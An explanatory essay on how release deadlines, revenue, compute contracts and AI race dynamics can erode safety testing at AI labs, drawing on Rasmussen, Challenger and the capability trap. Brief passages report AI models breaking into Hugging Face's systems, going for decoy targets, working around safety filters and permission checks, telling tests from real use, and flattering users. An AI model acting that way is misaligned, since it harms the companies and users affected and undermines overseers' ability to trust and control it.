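# How commercial deadlines lead to safety failures at AI labs, and which duties and records prevent it

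## How an AI model is released, and how a deadline can affect it

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains large general-purpose AI models and offers them to the public. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model is software that learns patterns from huge amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from writing text and computer code to operating other programs. Releasing a model takes a long series of steps, and most of the safety work comes late in the process. If an early step runs over and the launch date doesn't move, the later steps get less time. It is hard to establish how often labs let this happen, or whether anyone has been harmed as a result.

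### From training to launch

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes data collection as the first stage. Engineers and hired data workers collect text, images and code, much of it from the internet, and filter it. Filtering is the first safety step because it can remove material that contains dangerous knowledge. The lab then pretrains the model on the data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so that the model learns a broad range of information. Hurried filtering leaves dangerous material in the data, and the lab then has to suppress that knowledge in later stages. Cutting pretraining short mostly produces a weaker model, so a lab has little reason to do it. If pretraining overruns and the deadline is fixed, less time is left for the later stages.

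A newly pretrained model makes a poor assistant, so research teams train it further in a stage called post-training. They train it on chosen examples, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, partly based on human ratings. Much of the work of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, happens at this stage. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. If a deadline reduces the number of rounds, the model can be released with known problems that nobody has corrected.

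During training, a lab saves versions of the model, usually called checkpoints, though Anthropic calls them snapshots. The version that testers examine may differ from the one that customers get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026, describes an example. Two kinds of test needed more time than the rest: red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. Anthropic ran both on an earlier snapshot and used automated test scores to argue that it was comparable to the final one. This argument is reasonable, but it covers only what the automated tests measure. The less time there is between the last round of training and the launch, the more of the slow testing has to be done on a version that customers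 won't use.

Labs use new models on their own systems well before releasing them to the public. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, the first time it had done so. Internal use began on February 24, six weeks before the system card came out. OpenAI likewise made internal use of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, conditional on an alignment evaluation. If a lab rushes this check, it may fail to catch a model that goes on to do damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. If he is right, the start of internal use is also a deadline worth watching,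 although outsiders usually learn of it afterwards, if at all.

The lab's own staff run most of the safety evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities, unintended behaviour and openings for misuse. Anthropic's staff did so for its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to their *System Card* (2026). Automated tests are easy to repeat, but trials with human experts are slow, so they are the natural ones to drop when time is short. A missing test does not by itself point to a rushed schedule, though, because Anthropic sometimes omits uplift trials on purpose for models that do not push the frontier, reasoning that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Labs also need time to check the tests themselves. Late in the evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities, and an earlier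 cut-off might have left them uncorrected.

Labs also give external evaluators, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR, access to some models. The testing window is the time between the evaluators' first access to a model and the decision to release it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a short window limits testing. With three weeks or less, evaluators can try basic attacks and run public benchmarks, and they tend to find the obvious weaknesses. They usually cannot design a new test, build the extra software that brings out a model's full ability, or re-run a test that failed. As a result, they may miss a dangerous ability, which is called a false negative. These findings come from the literature, published evaluation reports and discussions with experts,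 not from an experiment comparing windows of different lengths.

A long testing window can also be a problem, because the lab may keep changing the model while evaluators work. Giving evaluators access is also largely voluntary. Testers told Axios that they had been given days instead of weeks, and Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on [the companies'] good side", which puts them in a weak position to ask for more time.

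Meanwhile the lab trains the model to refuse harmful requests, builds filters that block them, and limits who gets access. Red-teamers attack these safeguards, engineers fix the weaknesses they find, and then they begin another round. Less time means fewer rounds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. The post gives no original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how far the launch moved.

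Staff write up the tests in a system card, the report that a lab publishes with a model. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. The day after publishing it, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model and corrected the card's account of an outside group's findings. These errors were small, and there is no evidence that rushing caused them. It would be more serious if a hurried card left out details about which test ran on which version, because outsiders have little other information to judge by.

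The launch decision is the choice to approve, delay or cancel a release. At Anthropic, subject experts document their findings, colleagues comment, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on what the findings mean for the company's risk assessment. That officer works from the lab's safety framework, its written policy on which test results require safeguards, delay or a halt. A release decision can also go beyond the framework. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of partners for cyber defence, and noted that its framework had not required this. A rushed decision removes the chance to argue over ambiguous results. The people deciding can hardly act on results that arrive the night before a public launch, even if they have time to read them.

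After launch, staff and automated systems monitor the model's behavior, and the lab issues fixes. Some faults are so rare that they show up only in heavy use. Anthropic reported that monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A lab that launches before its monitoring is ready lacks this last safeguard. It can still patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that users have downloaded to run themselves.

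### Who sets the date

Testers often have little say over the launch date. An upstream party is anyone whose decision sets or tightens the schedule, such as an executive who announces a launch month, a customer waiting for a feature, an investor, or a cloud company that supplies the computing. These decisions put testers under production pressure, which is the push to meet output, cost or schedule targets when it competes with safety work.

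Production pressure can arise without an order from a manager. PSNet, a patient-safety site of the US government's health research agency, describes an anaesthetist who stepped in at the last minute after a colleague called in sick. He took the wrong vial from the refrigerator, and the patient needed help to breathe for about half an hour. He had never made this mistake before and attributed it to being rushed and stressed. The PSNet commentary defines production pressure to include covert as well as overt pressures and incentives, and covert pressure leaves few written records. *Production pressure and its relationship to safety* (Hashemian and Triantis, 2023) reviews research across technical systems and discusses the need for ways to monitor production pressure.

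In such cases, Australian road transport law makes everyone who influences a journey share the duty to keep it safe, a principle called chain of responsibility. Suppose a supermarket wants a load at 6 a.m. in a city 1,000 kilometres away, and the warehouse finishes loading at 8 p.m. the night before. The lorry driver now has to average 100 kilometres an hour for ten hours without a stop. He will speed, or skip his rest, or arrive late and perhaps lose the work. If he crashes, anyone who looks only at the road sees a tired man driving too fast, but the consignor who sent the goods, the scheduler who set the times and the supermarket receiving the goods all had a duty to keep the journey safe. *Regulatory Advice*, from Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR), lists ten roles that carry this duty. Nobody in these roles can transfer it to someone else, and the driver remains answerable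 under separate rules.

An evaluator who has five days to do a month's work is in a position somewhat like that of a driver on a tight deadline. But a missed test may be harder to investigate than a crash, because it may not lead to an event with a known time and place that an investigator can work back from.

### When a deadline counts as the cause

Every release has a date, so it is easy to blame the date when something goes wrong. To say that a deadline caused a safety failure takes four findings:

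1. A document shows that someone set a date or made a commitment.
2. Because of it, the lab shortened, skipped or overruled a safety step.
3. Harm or serious risk followed.
4. The missing step would probably have caught the problem.

Accident investigators reason in much the same way. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counts something as a contributing factor if, without it, the accident or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines "probable" as a likelihood of 66% or more, which is between the standards of proof used in civil and criminal courts. The bureau acknowledges in *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* that some critics have questioned this standard.

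The clause about other factors lets an investigator argue in two steps that the date led to the skipped test and that the skipped test let the harm through. Both steps together are less likely to be true than either one alone. If there is a 66% chance that the date caused the cut and a 66% chance that the full test would have prevented the harm, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only about 44%, which is less than even.

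Most public evidence about AI labs supports only the first two findings. Announcements give launch dates, and testers tell journalists about having little time to test, though often only the testers' own account links the short time to the launch date. Harm is harder to show because it may come months later or in a use that nobody reports, or the lab may be lucky and no harm may occur.

The hardest thing to show is that the missing step would have caught the problem. That takes test logs, the right checkpoint and the messages about the decision, most of which labs keep private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how developers evaluate their most advanced models. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards, and notes that models now more often distinguish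 a test from real use. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 10,800 prompts to have a 66% chance of finding it, the ATSB's threshold. A run of 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance, so if the lab cancelled a run of that size, the run would probably have missed the fault anyway.

Labs occasionally check after an incident whether their safeguards could have prevented it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested its production safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. This is the right kind of evidence, although OpenAI was assessing itself. The ATSB uses the label "other factor that increased risk" for conditions that investigators cannot firmly link to an accident, and it stresses that these conditions may still have contributed. Much of the public record on rushed AI testing fits this category.

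A failure caused by a push for user engagement, or by the lack of any test for the problem, can look from outside as if a deadline caused it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model involved both. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI soon withdrew it. OpenAI had run its checks before the release. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, it looked at hundreds of signals, including an A/B test that compared ratings and time spent among a small group of real users. OpenAI wrote in its own review that the behaviour tests had generally looked good and the users had seemed to like the update, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

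Imagining the same launch a month later helps show whether the deadline caused the failure. If the company would still have trusted the ratings, the fault lay in what it chose to measure. If nobody had a test for sycophancy, the extra month would have helped only if someone had spent it building one or following up the testers' unease. The Hugging Face case is a clearer example of a missing test. OpenAI afterwards built an evaluation with decoy targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for them in 56% of the tests. A deadline could not have made OpenAI skip that evaluation, because it did not yet exist. The GPT-4o case is less clear. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and a crowded schedule may be why nobody had turned the discussion into a test. That would be a separate claim about a deadline, and it would need its own dated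 document as evidence.

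## Where release dates come from

Labs seldom explain why they chose a launch date. Outsiders have to rely on announcements, news reports and, since October 2026, the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. These sources often show who wanted a model soon, but they rarely show that anyone set a specific release date.

### Rivals, events and promises

A lab that expects a rival's launch may move its own forward to get attention first, or rush out a response afterwards. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft showed a version of Bing that ran on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Close dates are weak evidence that a company moved its launch, because it may have planned to launch that week all along.

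A developer conference sets a firmer date, since the company books the venue and invites the press well ahead and then needs something to show. But the company can demonstrate a model on stage and release it weeks later, so the conference fixes the announcement date more than the release date. A public promise is even less binding. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users to expect the company's open-weight model later that summer instead of in June, and in July he postponed it again for more safety tests.

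### Customers

Customers can affect a lab's release schedule even when their contracts set no delivery date, if they are free to move to a rival as soon as it has a better model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, uses the company's Form S-1, which US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission before they first sell shares. Kahn reports that businesses paying by use brought Anthropic about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 80% of its revenue. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

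This may have happened in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before, based on figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker compared with others, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less in the summer, so the cause isn't settled.

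Anthropic has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in exchange for a fixed minimum spend. These contracts should ease the pressure to release on schedule, since a customer who has to pay for three years is unlikely to leave over a month's delay. The terms Kahn describes cover spending, not the delivery of a new model, so any claim that these contracts set a launch deadline is an inference.

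Government contracts can bring a different kind of pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over permitted uses, not release dates, but it shows that a large customer may punish a lab for keeping a safety limit.

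### Computing contracts

The biggest commitments in Anthropic's filings are for computing. Its amended filing of November 2 lists about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, and an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights, so Anthropic is not bound to pay the full amount. Still, Kahn reports that it owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much customers use its models, and the company told investors: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

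Bills due soon affect a launch date more than those due in 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stopped growing, the computing bill would exceed it. Anthropic would not go bankrupt quickly, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, but the bill gives executives a constant reason to want the next model released.

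During a one-month delay, however, the same chips still serve existing customers, so Anthropic loses only the extra revenue the new model would have earned that month and any customers who leave for rivals. A lab that rents capacity at short notice has more reason to avoid leaving chips idle during a safety review, because it pays higher rates. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on non-cash charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts.

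Some computing contracts contain delivery dates, but these bind the supplier. The investment firm InterCapital describes an agreement under which the chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips from 2027 through 2031. It also describes a contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion of computing a month through May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. The arrival of new chips probably influences when a lab starts training its next model, and therefore when the model is ready. Chip deliveries would then be an early cause of launch dates, though the contract terms don't prove it.

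OpenAI has similar obligations. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure cloud services. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, is backing huge debts for OpenAI's data centres while OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. These are promises to buy computing, and any effect on a particular model's release date is again an inference.

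### Investors and share listings

Investors in AI labs are often their suppliers too. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a November 2025 deal in which Microsoft committed up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion to Anthropic, alongside a $30 billion Azure commitment. According to InterCapital, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest another $25 billion, of which up to $20 billion depends on milestones. These milestones are the closest thing to a deadline in these investments. One might concern revenue or a product, which would give Amazon direct influence over the schedule, but this is a guess.

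A lab preparing to list its shares would like a strong model on sale before investors decide. Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft filing on June 1, 2026, and OpenAI followed on June 8, according to the research firm PitchBook (2026). The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that some analysts thought going first could be decisive because investors might not have the appetite for two such large offerings at once. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26 and expected its shares to start trading on November 19. No document shows that Anthropic or OpenAI moved a launch because of its listing, and Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had held back the training of a new model for more than a month to improve security.

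A listed company has to report its results every quarter. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* imagines OpenAI releasing a more powerful chatbot and analysts then calling Anthropic slow and too safe. Investors couldn't easily force a faster release by voting. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders, while a separate trust generally chooses the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Investors can still apply pressure through the share price, which affects how much the company can raise later and what its employees' shares are worth.

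### The race model

All these pressures are stronger when a rival may finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. The other teams' precautions do not affect these probabilities.

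Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At *μ* = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. Although the model doesn't include time, testing time fits the role of *s* well because each week of testing lets rivals catch up.

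Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two teams, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose a safety of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each wins half the time and succeeds in 80% of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.40. If only one team cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.42. That team therefore makes the cut, and the other has the same reason to do so.

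Both teams stop cutting safety at 0.5. Each then expects a payoff of 0.25, and a team that lowered its safety further to 0.4 would expect only 0.24. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and both teams are worse off than when they started. In general, a small cut of size *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds a risk of disaster of *ε* in the *1/n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s = μ/(en)*, or full safety if *μ/(en)* is greater than 1.

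Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.6. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, the stronger team wins, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, the equilibrium is *s = c/(en − e + 1)*. The teams choose 0.4 and 0.3, the stronger team wins again, and the risk is 60%. If each knows both capabilities, the risk rises to 80%. The stronger team can't stay at 0.5, because the weaker team could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, which it would prefer to losing. The stronger team has to drop to 0.2, where the weaker team could only tie by abandoning every precaution and would gain nothing by doing so. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by *e*, so the risk is higher when the teams are closer in capability.

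The formulas give these risks of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that chance might deal out:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Having more teams usually increases the danger. A team's risk-taking hurts it only if it wins, and it wins less often when there are more teams, so it has less to lose by taking risks. When capabilities are public, a larger field also tends to put the runner-up closer to the leader. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a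 weak team is less likely to come first in a field of five.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, customers don't care about safety, the race happens once, and the teams can't make agreements. They also assume that the teams judge the risk correctly, which real labs may not. I put the least weight on the claim that ignorance is safer. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder building trust and reaching agreements.

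### Models with other results

Safety can be a selling point if customers are able to detect unsafe development and punish it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams that compete over many rounds and share a market in proportion to their speed. Careful teams pay an extra cost and move more slowly. With some probability, customers find out about unsafe development and stop using the product. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, and a reckless team moves 1.5 times as fast. If one careful team competes with one reckless team, the careful one earns more per round once the chance of discovery is above 37.5%. This calculation leaves out the prize for finishing first, which would raise the threshold.

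Sharing the winnings can also weaken the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to test a promise by the winner to share its gains. Such a promise would make losing less bad, much as lowering *e* does. In the two-team example with public capabilities, halving *e* lowers the risk from 67% to 42%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe steps endanger only the company that takes them. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduced the game with language models as players, describes the rules. In each round, a company advances by 1 if it takes a safe step or 1.5 if it takes an unsafe one, and each unsafe step raises its risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader wins a prize.

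Let *p* be the chance that a company loses everything after playing unsafe throughout. Two companies that always play safe expect 59 points each, and two that never do expect 68 × (1 − *p*). If only one plays safe, it gets 5.4 and its rival expects 121.6 × (1 − *p*). When *p* is below about 0.515, the only equilibrium between these two strategies is for both companies to play unsafe. Above 0.921, both play safe. In between, either outcome is stable. At *p* = 0.7, a company would lose by switching to unsafe play against a safe rival (36 points instead of 59), but it would also lose by switching to safe play against an unsafe one (5 instead of 20), so two unsafe companies would have to switch together to benefit. The experiment's main finding was that falling behind drives players to take unsafe steps, which also suggests that a lab is most tempted to cut its testing in the weeks after a rival's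 launch.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share the risk of disaster and choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to full speed. The risk depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle. Firms have more reason to slow down when safety research progresses faster, the danger is greater or they are more patient. Both can stay slow because each expects the other to resume racing if it speeds up. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the technology.

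*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms under a common hazard, in which hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Firms trying to keep to a slower pace over years each need to see that the other is doing so. Information works differently in the 2013 model of a single race, where seeing a rival close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners.

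### Whether labs say they are racing

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that signatories acknowledged that no lab was in a position to slow down alone.

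The signatories did not all want the same thing. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces OpenAI's own statement, which refers to a need to slow down "at some point". The letter is good evidence that people inside the labs feel they are in a race, but it doesn't show that a rival determined any particular model's release date. It is also convenient for a company to believe that it can't stop alone.

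OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a lab can slow down alone for a time, although Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. In a passage on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls racing forward at all costs "absurd" but argues for continuing to train smarter models because the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. This argument has little to do with market share, but it is still about rivals, since the need for defence is more urgent if somebody else is building dangerous AI.

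Several state lawmakers have asked the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves and let third parties verify it, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Verification is the important part if firms are unwilling to wait for each other because their rivals could be hiding progress.

### Whether customers and insurers reward safety

The main counter-argument is that safety helps companies win customers. A bank or hospital doesn't want a model that leaks its data or breaks into other companies' systems, and it can switch to a competitor. Amodei has argued that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). But the same article reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors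 and affect revenue growth.

Customers care about some kinds of safety more than others. They notice leaks and unreliable answers in their own work. They are much less likely to notice that a lab skipped a test for help with biological weapons, and most of the resulting harm would fall on other people. The model in *To regulate or not* depends on customers finding out about unsafe work and then leaving. For many of the most serious risks, customers would have to rely on external evaluators and system cards to find out. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also shows that safety limits can lose a lab a customer, and the company warned that the dispute might lead others to delay purchases.

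Insurers could in principle reward careful labs with lower premiums, and they have an incentive to examine risks that customers don't see. But this only works for harms they are willing to cover. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lab that can't buy insurance for such an incident doesn't get a lower premium for testing against it.

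## How schedule pressure wears down safety work

Deadline pressure usually weakens safety over months or years, as many people make small cuts that each look reasonable. Managers seldom order anyone to skip a safety check. Researchers have described several ways this gradual weakening happens, and official investigators have looked for it after major accidents in spaceflight and aviation.

### Drift towards the boundary

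In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes an organisation as moving inside a space with three edges. The organisation goes out of business if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Inside this space, people have a lot of freedom under the rules and keep trying small changes in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

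Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, which gives the random movement a direction. Both pressures push the organisation away from the first two edges, so it will probably drift towards the edge where accidents happen. Rasmussen writes mostly about cost, but a deadline should have the same effect because it also rewards people for doing less.

People see the savings from dropping a safety check at once, but they usually can't see the safety they have lost, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence and removing one has no immediate effect. Suppose three independent checks each miss one fault in ten. Together they let through one fault in 1,000. If one department drops its check, one in 100 gets through. If a second department drops its check without knowing about the first, one in ten gets through, though each department believes the other two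 checks are still in place.

Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, in Belgium. Different parts of the operation had separately decided passenger numbers, lorry loads, crew working patterns and sailing times, and none could easily see how its decisions combined with the others. He thought that if someone prevents one trigger for such an accident, another will probably set it off later, so the last mistake before the accident explains little.

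He also doubted common remedies. If engineers add a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only as long as somebody keeps them going. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. His evidence is limited because it comes largely from inquiries into disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, which can't show how many organisations drifted in the same way and had no accident.

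### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

An organisation can also lose track of the boundary because crossing it before did no harm. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched on January 28, 1986, after several postponements. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2016) reconstructs the night before the launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision*.

The forecast was unusually cold for Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that the cold would harden the O-rings, the rubber-like seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. In a teleconference of 34 engineers and managers, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). That was the O-ring temperature on the coldest launch so far, when hot gas had got past one of the main seals. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA,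 objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule at the last minute. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked.

Thiokol's staff then talked privately for about half an hour. A senior vice president said it was time for a management decision. That left the engineers out, and four managers voted to launch. Mulloy and a colleague telephoned the shuttle programme's manager that night about ice on the launch pad, but did not mention the argument over the seals. NASA launched the next morning at 36°F (2°C). Challenger broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died.

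After a presidential commission held televised hearings on the Challenger disaster, the accepted explanation became production pressure and wrongdoing by managers. Vaughan looks back to earlier flights, when hot gas had charred and sometimes eroded the O-rings, which the designers had not expected. Engineers investigated and made repairs each time, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a departure from the design or the rules so often that it becomes normal to them.

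*System Effects* explains why warnings about the shuttle were hard to read at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage might follow one with damage, which suggested the repair had worked. Others seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

Schedule pressure plays a narrower role in this account than in the commission's. NASA stopped flights for dangers that everyone recognised, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not give up schedule time and resources to fully analyse an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. More layers of review didn't help, because senior officials relied on the project teams' own analysis and each layer passed the same conclusion upwards. An AI lab would follow a similar pattern if it released a model despite a worrying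 test result, saw no harm, and then accepted the same result for its next model.

### The capability trap

Pressure can also damage a team's ability to do the work. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, treat output as hours worked multiplied by capability, which is how much people get done in an hour. Capability depends on things like maintained machines, training and good documentation. It declines if nobody spends time on it, but only after a delay.

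Suppose a team spends 32 hours of a 40-hour week testing models and the other 8 improving its test tools, which is just enough to keep its capability steady. When a deadline approaches, the team moves all 8 hours to testing. Output immediately rises by 25%, because the team now tests for 40 hours instead of 32. If neglecting the tools then reduces the team's capability by 5% each month, after *m* months its output is 1.25 × 0.95<sup>*m*</sup> times what it was at the start.

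| Months since the change | Output if the team keeps testing for 40 hours | Output if it goes back to 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125% | 100% |
| 1 | 119% | 95% |
| 2 | 113% | 90% |
| 3 | 107% | 86% |
| 4 | 102% | 81% |
| 5 | 97% | 77% |
| 12 | 68% | 54% |

Output falls below its starting level during the fifth month. By about the ninth month, the shortfall has cancelled out all the extra work the team did earlier. Returning to the old timetable after five months would immediately cut output from 97% to 77%, and the tools would take time to recover. A manager with another deadline coming will find that hard to accept, which is why Repenning and Sterman call it a trap.

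The 5% monthly decline is only an illustration. If the decline were 1% a month, output would stay above its starting level for 22 months, and the shortcut would seem harmless until then. In this model, one short push does little harm, because a team that goes back to working on its tools after a month has lost only 5% of its capability. But a team that makes the same push for every launch may never catch up.

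Managers can draw the wrong lesson from the early gain. Repenning and Sterman imagine a manager who wants six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. The employees find two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees the six extra hours, concludes that people weren't working hard enough, and presses harder next time. Staff have reasons to keep quiet about the shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped somebody else would have to admit a problem first.

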